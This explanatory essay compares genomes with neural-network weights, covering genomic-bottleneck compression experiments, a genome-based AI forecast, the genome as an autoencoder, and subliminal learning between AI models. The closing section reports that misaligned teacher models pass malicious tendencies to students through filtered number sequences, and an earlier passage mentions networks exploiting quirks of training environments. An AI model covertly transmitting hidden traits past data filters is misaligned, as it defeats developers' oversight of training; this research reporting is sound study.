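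Such an extension would not apply to every change in the weights. Most of the distance that evolution strategies moved the model was accidental, and would have been much the same with random scores. Genomes also accumulate changes that selection neither favoured nor removed, and Hoy and colleagues note that the evolution of an influenza virus shows a similar random walk. Before asking what a stretch of DNA is for, a biologist has to ask whether selection affected it, and the same question applies to a change in a weight.

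## Experiments that compress a network into a small genome

A human genome is far too small to list the connections of a human brain, whereas a file of weights lists every connection of its network. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) based an argument about AI on this difference.

Zador's argument starts with how little many animals need to learn. Colts walk within hours of birth, and young spiders are ready to hunt. By contrast, one network that answered questions about pictures had trained on more than 10 million questions and answers. A child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, to collect as many in a year. Zador argues that most animal behaviour isn't learned, because the genome shapes the brain's connections before the animal has any experience. Many AI researchers supposed instead that animals must have a better learning algorithm,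 one that doesn't need labelled answers.

Oldfield mice, for example, dig long burrows with an emergency exit, while closely related deer mice dig simpler ones. Oldfield pups that grow up with deer mice still dig like their genetic parents. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a more extreme case, in which experimenters blocked all activity in the neurons of developing fish. The fish could swim and respond to what they saw as soon as the activity returned.

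Zador accepts that animals also learn, and that humans may learn for longer than any other species. Often the genome supplies a framework that experience fills in. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, but the contents of the map depend on where they are. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it would have to learn where the local groves are.

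### Counting the bits

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. At two bits each, they hold 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is roughly an hour of streaming video. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. Suppose a list goes through the neurons in order and names the target of each synapse. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the whole list takes

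10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 460 terabytes. This is some 600,000 times what the genome could hold if it described nothing but the brain, and the list doesn't yet say how strong each synapse is. A cleverer format would save only about a quarter of the space. For the cortex alone, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Zador works, gives a figure of 280 terabytes, or 400,000 times the capacity of the genome.

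Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. He suggests that the small size of our genome may be an advantage, since it could have been larger. The inference is weak, because even a genome as large as the lungfish's would be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has room for a complete list of the connections between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons needs 302² = 91,204 bits. The genome has about 100 million letters and, at two bits per letter, could hold more than 2,000 such tables. The worm may still build its nervous system by more general rules rather than from a list.

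A language model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 × 10¹² bits, or 140 gigabytes, which is nearly 190 times the size of the human genome. The file stores each weight separately, and a computer can run the model as soon as it loads the file, without having to grow anything first. The closest biological counterpart to this file would be a complete map of an adult's synapses and their strengths, which parents don't pass on to their children.

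The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, although such a grid wouldn't do anything interesting. The arithmetic doesn't show whether a short rule can produce a network with a useful skill.

### A small network that generates a large one

Zador and three colleagues tested this on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a much larger "phenotype" network. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network, g, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them:

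wᵢⱼ = g(label of i, label of j)

Running the small genome on the labels of every pair of connected neurons gives all the network's weights. The labels stand in for the surface molecules on real neurons that help growing nerve fibres find their partners.

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly by gradient descent, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small network to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
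3. Use the small network to generate a full set of weights, and put these into the large network in place of the trained ones.
4. Return to the brief training in step 1, now starting from the generated weights, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

The small network cannot memorise the weights one by one, so only their regularities survive from one cycle to the next. Over many cycles, the large network settles on weights that both work well and follow a compact rule. In effect, the procedure tries to minimise

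E₀ + λH

where E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much size matters. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues chose a size and then made the error as small as they could.

The digit network has 784 inputs, 800 units in the middle and 10 outputs, for a total of 636,010 parameters (weights and biases). One of the genomes had 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer. The researchers also compressed a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. They tested the networks on images not used in training.

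| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 361 times | 56% | 89% |

A network with random weights scores about 10% on either task. Shuffling the digit network's generated weights also lowered its score to 10%, so its performance depended on which neurons each weight connected, not just on the sizes of the weights.

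In the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters kept almost all its skill when compressed 492-fold into a genome, and did well up to about 3,500-fold compression. This network had less skill to preserve, because ordinary training only doubled the score of a random network.

Shuvaev and colleagues use a simple model to explain why natural selection would favour a good start. If an animal responds correctly a fraction c of the time, its chance of still being alive changes by

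p(t+1) = p(t) [1 − α(1 − c)]

at each step, where α is how dangerous mistakes are. With α at 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time runs a 0.6% risk of dying at each step. One that starts at 10% runs a 9% risk until it has learned something. The model leaves out parental care, which may be why mammals can afford to be helpless for so long.

These results show that a compact rule can encode a skill, but they don't show how evolution found such rules. Step 2 rewrites the genome using what the large network has learned, which amounts to inheriting acquired traits. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. The compression figures also leave out some of the information the large network starts with, since the researchers chose its architecture by hand and labeled each input neuron with its position in the image. Even a compression factor of 3,500 is far below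 the brain's 600,000.

### Does a smaller genome generalise better?

Zador hoped that the bottleneck, besides saving space, might favor rules that are useful for many tasks, because a small genome cannot hold every detail of one task. The evidence for this is mixed.

A genome trained on digits did not help a network learn Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing in the same format. The network learned slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that recognizing digits is too simple a task to teach a network anything general about images.

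The researchers had more success transferring weights from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers. A network that started from random weights needed about 20 passes through the photographs, while one that started with all the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network needed one. Weights generated by a genome 92 times smaller worked equally well. When only the first layer was transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes with generated weights and 4.8 with copied weights. But transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Apparently, the early layers hold features common to many pictures, while the last layers hold features specific to CIFAR-10.

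The most interesting case for claims about goals is HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is rewarded for moving forward quickly. Networks that started from random weights often made the runner move in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or flipping over and gliding on its back, while those that started from a compressed genome made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than networks with weights copied from a fully trained network, which first had to unlearn the odd movements.

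This suggests that compression can discourage strategies that exploit a quirk of the training environment. However, the genome was only 4.9 times smaller than the network, and the simplest strategy in this experiment happened to be the one the researchers wanted. Compression would not help in the maze with red doors, where the unwanted goal is as simple as the intended one.

Compression also did not speed up learning on the original task. The compressed CIFAR-10 networks started higher up the usual learning curve and then followed it at the usual rate. This is evidence against the stronger part of Zador's 2019 argument, that inborn wiring lets animals learn very rapidly. A small experiment with real wiring gives his argument more support. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), Zador's student Nikhil Bhattasali gave an artificial network the wiring of about two dozen *C. elegans*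 neurons, and it learned to swim much faster than a network without that wiring.

### Rules for types of neuron

A genome does not determine one exact brain. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) notes that chance events during development make the connections vary in ways that nobody could predict from the genome alone. Lachi and colleagues built this into the bottleneck. They divide the neurons of each layer into types, and their genome stores a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each pair of types. The weight of a connection from a neuron of type i to a neuron of type j is then a random draw:

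w ~ Normal(μᵢⱼ, σᵢⱼ²)

Two layers of 1,000 neurons each can have a million connections between them. With 20 types in each layer, the genome needs only 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 numbers to describe them all.

On digits and CIFAR-10, the earlier method without randomness did better at low compression, and the random method did better at high compression. Networks drawn at random also did better on average than a single network built from the mean weights. A plausible reason is that random differences let neurons of the same type compute different things. If every connection between two types had the same weight, all neurons of one type would compute the same thing, and a layer of 1,000 neurons would be no more useful than a layer of 20.

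The variation may also help a population survive. Lachi and colleagues drew 100 networks from one genome to control a simulated four-legged "ant", and tested each network with normal legs and with longer ones. The networks differed widely in how well they controlled each body. If the environment or the body changes, some networks may therefore still work even though others fail. Selection could not act on these differences, because the networks all have the same genome.

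Real brains contain many neurons of the same type. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* reports that 131,811 neurons of the fruit fly fall into 8,453 types, so there are about 240 times fewer possible pairs of types than pairs of neurons. Other researchers simulated large parts of the fly's visual system with only 734 free parameters by setting them for each type instead of each neuron.

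### Later experiments

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) trains the small network directly, using gradient descent on the errors that the large network makes with the generated weights, instead of alternating between training the large network and fitting the small one to it. In one task, the large network receives a string of ones and zeros and must compute, for every n up to some limit N, whether the last n digits contain an odd number of ones. The large network gains a module each time N rises by one, and the small network generates the connections from each module to the next. With 80 neurons per module and N at 40, it generates 38 × 80² = 243,200 connections. The small network stays nearly the same size however many modules there are.

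In modules with fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections also withstood random noise better than directly trained ones, but the reduction in parameters was modest.

Others have tried to make the growth step more realistic. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) found that networks grown from a compact genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. Part of this advantage may arise because the two groups' weights came from different distributions, and the comparison rests on only 65 competent random networks. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026), an evolved generator produces the connections for any stage of development from the neurons' positions and the animal's age. The researchers still prescribe which neurons exist at each stage and where they are, so the generator controls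 the wiring but not the growth of the body.

In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues tested how much behaviour wiring can produce without training. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, they connected a model of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord to a simulated body. One fixed rule turned odours and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly found its way around obstacles to nearly every source of odour, and it could not do this without the real wiring. This supports Zador's claim that wiring can be enough for useful behaviour. But the wiring map came from an adult, whose experience may have altered some connections, and nobody has yet shown that a rule small enough for a fly's genome would produce that wiring.

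### Weights before and after training

In these experiments, the genome corresponds to a compact rule that sets a network's weights before it learns from its own experience. The trained weights correspond to an adult's synapses. This agrees with the mapping that groups the genome with the training code.

An ordinary neural network also has a rule for its initial weights, but the rule contains very little information. Developers draw the weights at random from a simple distribution. Lachi and colleagues treat this as the special case of a genome with only one type of neuron. A language model starts pretraining with only its architecture and these random weights.

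Zador suggested that training could just as well be called "supervised evolution" as "supervised learning", because it has to supply both what animals inherit and what they learn. This describes pretraining fairly, and it explains why neither mapping fits a language model perfectly. The model's weights contain the equivalent of both instincts and schooling, with no boundary between them. A copy of a model that is about to be fine-tuned also starts with everything the original learned, while an animal's offspring start with only what passes through the genome.

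Zador's predictions about AI have held up less well than his account of animals. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, and doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough to match even a mouse. Language models that started from random weights have since far surpassed four-year-olds in both language and reasoning. A network with enough training data evidently doesn't need a genome to acquire these abilities, though Zador's observation that animals manage with much less data still holds.

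Yudkowsky and Soares based part of their pessimism on this size limit, since a model's weights have room for many separate habits that a genome could not hold. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a survey co-written with Zador, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) discuss a proposal to give AI guardrails by training it on something like the sequence of problems our ancestors faced as they evolved. They describe many of the ideas in the survey as embryonic. The bottleneck experiments offer limited support for this proposal, since their tasks were simple and compression changed the kind of strategy a network used only in HalfCheetah.

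### A forecast based on the size of the genome

To forecast when AI would transform the world, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. One of six hypotheses, the genome anchor, set the model's number of parameters at about the number of bytes in the human genome, roughly 750 million. Cotra put more weight on three hypotheses based on existing neural networks, which gave a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 400,000 times as many. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, these three together received 65% of the weight.

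The genome anchor assumed that a transformative model with 750 million parameters would also perform about 10¹⁶ operations for each second of thinking at human speed, so it did not imply that any model of that size would be transformative. That is about 13 million operations per parameter, while Cotra expected ordinary networks to perform between 0.1 and 1,000 per parameter. As Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, the anchor also assumed that a single data point would take several years of experience, much as evolution takes a lifetime to test whether a mutation helps.

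OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, had already passed this count before the forecast appeared. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra repaired, is close to the anchor's size and is small by today's standards, while a model with 70 billion weights has more than 90 times as many as the anchor. None of these models performs close to 13 million operations per parameter per second, so they don't test the hypothesis as Cotra stated it. Developers instead used many more parameters and far less computation for each.

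Another problem with the anchor, visible from the start, is that it leaves out what people learn after birth. The size of the genome limits what a person can inherit, but an adult's abilities also depend on decades of learning, which the brain stores in its synapses. A model with a genome's worth of parameters would have to do all that learning in context, after training.

The overall forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to the blog essay *Biological Anchors*. A later essay on the same blog, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with foreseeing how much AI would gain from scale, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

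## The genome described as a generative model

Mitchell, a geneticist, and Cheney, a computer scientist, apply an idea from neural networks to biology, the reverse of what Zador's group did. They compare the genome to the compressed code inside a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. In their proposal, evolution acts as the encoder, the genome holds the compressed variables, and the growing embryo decodes them into a body.

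### Blueprints, programs and recipes

Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, but no stretch of DNA corresponds to an ear or a kneecap. Mitchell and Cheney add that a blueprint usually shows the finished building without explaining how to build it, and that the comparison leaves too little room for chance. Genetically identical animals turn out differently even when raised in nearly identical conditions.

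The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and, independently, Jacob and Monod introduced the comparison between the genome and a program in 1961. Mayr wanted a scientific way to say that development heads towards an end, while Jacob and Monod had shown that genes can switch other genes on and off. Biologists are trying to explain why development follows a regular series of steps. A thunderstorm also goes through regular stages without any cloud containing a list of them, so the regularity of development doesn't imply that DNA contains a matching list of instructions.

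A recipe is a closer comparison. A baker mixes the ingredients and sets the oven, but chemical reactions form the cake, so no two cakes are exactly alike. The comparison still doesn't explain how a genome sets the conditions for development. Developmental systems theorists call the genome a resource that the organism draws on, along with the egg and the environment. Mitchell and Cheney consider this description too vague and want a comparison that biologists can turn into equations and simulations.

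### An autoencoder for horses

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder reduces each input to a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder builds an approximation of the input from them. The loss measures how far this approximation is from the original.

Suppose the data are three measurements of many horses, in centimetres: shoulder height, body length and leg length. Big horses tend to be big in all three, so a single latent variable z can do most of the work. After training, the encoder might compute

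z = (height + length + leg − 375) / 25

and the decoder might compute

height = 150 + 10z, length = 150 + 10z, leg = 75 + 5z

A horse that measures 162, 158 and 80 gets the code z = 1, and the decoder returns 160, 160 and 80. This reconstruction keeps the pattern that horses share but loses the horse's small peculiarities. Given a new code, such as −0.4, the decoder returns 146, 146 and 73, the measurements of a plausible horse that was not in the data.

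A larger autoencoder may not be this tidy. It might give ponies codes near 3 and carthorses codes near 800, with nothing sensible in between. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that random codes therefore usually produce meaningless outputs. The variational autoencoder, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013, solves this by having the encoder give a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each input instead of a single code. The decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training minimises the sum

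reconstruction error + ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The second term is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, and it grows as the codes move away from zero or become very precise. For a horse with μ = 1 and σ = 0.2, it is about 1.6. Keeping this term small packs the codes around zero and makes neighbouring ones overlap, so a random draw from a standard bell curve will usually decode to something like a horse.

### From DNA to a body

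In Mitchell and Cheney's comparison, the letters of DNA are the latent variables, and the single cell from which an animal grows is the bottleneck. The cells of the embryo decode the genome in stages, and the sequence of cell types may correspond to the layers of a decoder.

DNA doesn't have to describe the physics of this process, such as the tension in cell membranes or the folding of proteins. Apart from the sequences of proteins and RNA, DNA specifies how readily particular molecules bind to one another, which steers physical processes that would happen anyway. Mitchell and Cheney illustrate this with a drawing that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball, which represents a cell, rolls down a landscape whose valleys represent types of cell. Underneath, ropes attached to pegs, which represent genes, pull the landscape into shape. Many ropes affect each valley, and one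 peg can pull on several places.

The picture accounts for polygenic and pleiotropic traits. It also accounts for robustness, because cutting one rope seldom moves a valley. Robustness lets mutations accumulate with little effect until they combine in a new way or the environment changes. The landscape can have more than one final valley, just as a single ant genome can produce workers, soldiers or queens, depending on conditions.

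Mitchell and Cheney use networks that generate pictures of faces to explain how breeders can change one trait without changing the rest, even if every gene affects many traits. A user of such a network can alter a person's age or add glasses and leave the other features alone, although each feature depends on many variables. To see how this can work with genes, suppose one variant raises both height and boldness by one unit, while another raises height by one and lowers boldness by one. Selection for height favours both variants, which together add two units of height and leave boldness unchanged.

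Mitchell said in *Discussion w/ Kevin Mitchell, Nick Cheney, & Ben Hartl*, a Thoughtforms Life podcast with the biologist Michael Levin, that they hadn't been thinking about this when they started and that it "popped out of the comparison". But geneticists already had the mathematics for it. In Lande's equation, the two variants contribute opposite amounts to the covariance between height and boldness, so the covariance is zero if they are equally common and vary independently. Pavličev and Cheverud (2015) had also reviewed evidence that pleiotropy itself evolves, because other genes can change which traits a variant affects and in which direction. In a simulation reported in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* (2023), mutations came to affect two traits together when the environment kept favouring related changes in both, but not when it favoured unrelated changes.

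The separation between traits is also incomplete. Czesak, Fox and Wolf (2006) point out in *Experimental Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity* that selection on one trait often changes genetically correlated ones too. Mitchell and Cheney's comparison explains how traits can become separable, but a breeder can't use it to determine which traits are separable.

### Gene networks that remember

The comparison is most exact for gene regulation. *Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks* describes a standard model, by the biologist Andreas Wagner, in which the activity of gene i at step s of development is

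gᵢ(s) = f( Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ gⱼ(s − 1) )

Gᵢⱼ is the effect of gene j on gene i, positive if j promotes i and negative if j represses i. The formula is the same as for a unit in a neural network, with regulatory links as the weights, but the genes' activity at one step becomes the input to the same network at the next. After enough steps the pattern of activity often settles, and the settled pattern represents the adult phenotype in the model.

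Selection strengthens such links between genes when it favours their traits together. Suppose some environments favour both wings and long legs, and others favour neither. A mutation that makes the wing gene promote the leg gene is useful in both kinds of environment, so selection favours it. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar rule for the brain, in which connections grow stronger between neurons that are active at the same time. Networks that follow Hebb's rule can store several patterns and restore a whole pattern from part of it.

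Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"* that gene networks can evolve this kind of memory. They simulated evolution in an environment that alternated between target phenotypes. Afterwards, development from a random starting pattern tended to reproduce one of the past targets, and the network could complete a target from a fragment. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* (2024) treats cell types as such memories, which the network can recover from a noisy start.

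In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested whether evolved networks could also produce suitable bodies that selection had never favoured, because a memory of past bodies is of limited use when conditions change. They used eight insect-like patterns built from four parts, such as antennae and forewings, but only three of the patterns served as targets for selection. Each part was either present or absent and was represented by four traits that always went together. The simulated organisms inherited a starting pattern of gene activity and a set of regulatory links, and their fitness depended on how closely the adult matched the current target. After the networks had evolved, the researchers kept the links, supplied random starting patterns and recorded which adults developed.

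| How the environment behaved | What the evolved networks produced |
|---|---|
| Target changed every 2 generations | One compromise that matched none of the three targets |
| Every 40,000 generations | The three targets and, less often, three new members of the class |
| Every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Every 20,000, with noisy targets or a cost for strong links | Mostly the three targets, but new members more often than without noise or cost |
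| Every 20,000, with an equal cost for every link | All eight members |

The result for noisy targets matches a standard lesson of machine learning. A network that trains for too long on a few examples starts to memorise their accidental details, and random noise makes those details harder to memorise. The simulated organisms likewise improved on both old and new targets at first, then kept improving on the old ones while getting worse on the new ones.

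A simplified calculation shows why a fixed penalty on every link worked best. In it, a present part is +1 and an absent one is −1. Under Hebb's rule, the link between two parts is the average product of their states over the three targets. Three examples can't split evenly, so this average is never zero. If two parts match in two targets and differ in the third, it is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, even though the parts are independent in the class as a whole. Traits within one part always go together, so the links between them are at full strength. A fixed penalty can therefore remove the weak, accidental links and keep the strong ones, whereas a penalty that rises with a link's strength mainly shrinks the strong links and leaves the weak ones in place.

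Kouvaris and colleagues chose targets that suit this remedy, since their insects are combinations of independent parts. The penalty had to be about the right size, because organisms learned nothing when it was too high. The models are also limited by assumptions taken from neural networks that don't hold for real genes. For instance, they allow the amount of a gene's product in a cell to be negative, which is impossible. *How to fit in*, a study of how cells respond to their surroundings, dropped that assumption and still found that evolved networks could sometimes respond well to conditions they had never encountered.

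A network can remember and generalise without having goals. *Evolutionary Connectionism*, a 2016 review by Watson and colleagues, gives the example of particles joined by springs that weaken under stress. As the springs weaken, the arrangement comes to reflect the forces that have acted on it, much as a gene network reflects past selection. Memory and generalisation are therefore weak evidence of agency, whether in a genome or in a neural network's weights.

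### Code or decoder?

In the horse example, z describes one horse, while the numbers 150, 10, 75 and 5 belong to the decoder, which uses them for every horse. *Generative Modeling* (2025) likewise uses one symbol for the latent variables and another for the decoder's weights. Mitchell and Cheney give the genome both roles, identifying the latent variables with the letters of DNA but also describing the genome as a network whose weights evolution adjusts. In *Unlocking nature's code* (2025), Trinity College Dublin's announcement of their work, evolution also adjusts the weights and thereby shapes the variables.

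The two roles can be separated in the organisms modelled by Kouvaris and colleagues. The starting pattern works like a latent code, because changing it selects a different adult from those the network can produce. The regulatory links work like a decoder's weights, because they determine which adults are possible. In a real genome, the same DNA holds both kinds of information. One could treat the DNA shared by a whole species as the decoder and the variants that distinguish individuals as the code, but the division would shift over time, because any letter can mutate and a new variant can spread to the whole species.

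Mitchell and Cheney instead count the genome and the fertilised egg together as the generative model, and the genome alone as the compressed representation. The egg supplies the first proteins that read the DNA, so the embryo starts with a decoder. The embryo then keeps rebuilding that decoder, since each new type of cell makes proteins that read other parts of the genome, and it also adds chemical marks to the DNA. By contrast, an ordinary autoencoder's decoder is finished before anyone uses it to generate something new, and decoding leaves the code unchanged. A horse decoder that worked like an embryo would have to work out the numbers 150 and 10 from z before using them to calculate a horse's height. The small network of Shuvaev and colleagues is a closer match in this respect, because it generates the weights of a larger network.

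The encoder fits the analogy less well than the decoder. A trained encoder takes a picture of a horse and calculates its code, but nothing in evolution measures a successful body and writes the result into DNA. *Riemannian Generative Decoder* (2025) describes a method closer to evolution, the deep generative decoder, which has no encoder. It treats each example's code as a set of adjustable numbers and improves the codes and the decoder together. The method still learns by trying to reproduce example horses, though, and selection has no model animal to compare a body with.

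Mitchell and Cheney point out two further differences. A variational autoencoder gets its variety from random draws of the code, while in an embryo the randomness comes from the molecules that do the decoding. A new model also usually starts with random weights and has to learn its own compressed code, while an organism inherits a code that has already evolved. This second difference has shrunk because developers now often start from the weights of an existing model.

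An individual animal therefore corresponds to one output of a trained model, not to a newly trained model. This limits what the comparison can explain about goals, since a generated picture of a horse doesn't graze or run from wolves. Mitchell and Cheney set out to explain how an animal gets its form, and they leave open how the animal comes to learn and want things.

### Objections from biologists

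Developmental systems theorists do not seem to have published a direct reply, but some of their earlier objections apply. In an essay for The New Atlantis, the biologist Pagnotta (2017) traced talk of genetic instructions back to preformationism, the discredited idea that the adult form is already present in the embryo. Mitchell and Cheney avoid the crude version, since their latent variables don't look like a body, but they still hold that the genome stores information about the organism's form. According to *Developmental Ecological Psychology meets organicist biology* (2025), the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb thought that development itself generates new information, which would make "decoding" the wrong word for what an embryo does.

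The biologist Paul Weiss objected to dividing credit between genes and environment at all. *The Organism as a System* (2026) recounts his comparison with a gas, whose volume depends on both temperature and pressure, so it makes no sense to attribute some of its cubic centimetres to temperature and the rest to pressure. An autoencoder illustrates the same point, because a code produces nothing without a decoder, and a different decoder would produce a different output from the same code.

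Mitchell and Cheney accept that development needs more than DNA, but they maintain that the genome has a distinctive role. They note that although the egg's proteins and the packaging of its DNA are also inherited, the parents' genomes directed the making of both. This argument is not decisive, because the parents' genomes had also needed eggs. Their view gets better support from Shea's test of whether a resource evolved to pass on selected traits, which DNA meets and the molecules in a fly's egg do not.

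Planarians, flatworms that can regrow a body from a fragment, are a harder case. Levin said in the podcast that the only planarian lines with lasting changes of form are ones such as the two-headed worms from Levin's laboratory, and that these come from altered electrical states of the tissue, not from mutations. Mitchell thought that planarians may need their genome mainly to make proteins and may rely on it less than other animals do to regulate their development. If so, how much of an animal's form its genome stores may vary between species.

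Mitchell also expected critics to complain that biologists were just borrowing the latest technology as a metaphor, as people once compared the brain to clocks and hydraulics. Mitchell answered that a trained network isn't a program in the old sense, because what it has learned is spread over its weights and not set out in steps. Nicholson (2014), which had already criticised treating organisms as machines, suggests that Nicholson would probably object to this comparison too. But Mitchell and Cheney claim only that a genome and an autoencoder share some abstract principles, not that a genome is an autoencoder.

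### Predictions that an older metaphor would not make

If all variation in form passes through the same decoder, mutations and random accidents of development should tend to change a body in similar ways. *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales unveils dialectical relationships* (2025) found a strong correlation between these two patterns of variation in wings. Waddington's landscape also predicts such a correlation, though a blueprint does not, so the result supports the general idea of development as a shared filter more than it supports the autoencoder.

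Simulations give some support to the claim that indirect encoding helps evolution. Hartl, a physicist who works with Levin, described experiments in which evolution could alter a simulated body directly or adjust small networks inside its cells, and the cells then organised themselves. When the system was noisy, evolution used the cells' networks effectively and could then adapt them more easily to a similar body.

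Mitchell and Cheney hold that compression forces a system to learn general patterns, and Kouvaris and colleagues got their best results by penalising links. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, instead applies newer learning theory to genomes and argues that larger networks generalise better. As a network grows, its errors on new examples first fall, then rise to a peak at about the size where it can just fit its training data, and then fall again. A much larger network can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find the simple ones. Frank predicts that yeast should cope better than bacteria with unfamiliar conditions because its gene regulation is more complex, and that old regulatory circuits should generalise better than recent ones.

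The two views may be compatible. Frank notes that penalising complexity smooths out the peak in errors, so a penalty on links may help most in networks that have barely enough of them. But the two views would lead biologists to look for different things in a genome. The blueprint and recipe metaphors offered no such guidance. Frank's article presents no new data. To test its main prediction, biologists would have to compare yeast and bacteria in conditions new to both lineages, then separate the effect of yeast's larger regulatory network from the many other differences between them.

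## Traits that pass from one AI model to another

Developers often build a new model from an existing one, so many models in use have something like a parent. Traits can pass between models in three ways. A developer can copy a weight file, which almost never introduces errors and so creates almost no variation. A developer can also fine-tune the copy for a new purpose, or use distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Distillation transfers no weights, so one would expect the student to learn only what the outputs show.

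### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can also acquire traits that its teacher's outputs don't show. They called this subliminal learning. In an example from Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, a teacher that preferred owls continued sequences of whole numbers. A student trained on these numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal.

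In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It has these steps:

1. Give a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction, that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue short number sequences, adding up to ten numbers to each, until it has written 30,000 replies.
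3. Discard every reply that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these replies, without the system prompt. This is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Training on numbers might by itself change a model's answers, so a second student serves as a control. It learns in the same way, but from numbers that the original model wrote without the instruction.

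The effect can be very large. In a version of the experiment with politicians, the control student of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful traits pass on too. Students of misaligned teachers gave more malicious answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data.

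Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate the numbers written by a teacher model that favored pandas from the control numbers. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

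That rules out only simple differences, which do matter in some models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) generated artificial sequences by drawing every number at random, with probabilities based only on how often the teacher had chosen each number as the first in a sequence. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, but only 5% to 36% in versions of the larger OLMo-1B. Even so, the frequent appearance of a number such as 347 has no obvious connection with elephants.

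### Why shared weights help

In the original experiments, subliminal learning worked only between very similar networks, such as separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the theorem in two steps.

Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights and that the teacher then changes by Δ, a list with one entry per weight. Let J be the table of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on each output. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in proportion to

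δ = JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The sum of the products of matching entries shows whether the student moves the same way as the teacher:

Δ · δ = |JΔ|²

Because a square is never negative, the student's first step points partly in the same direction as the teacher's change whenever that change affects the outputs at all.

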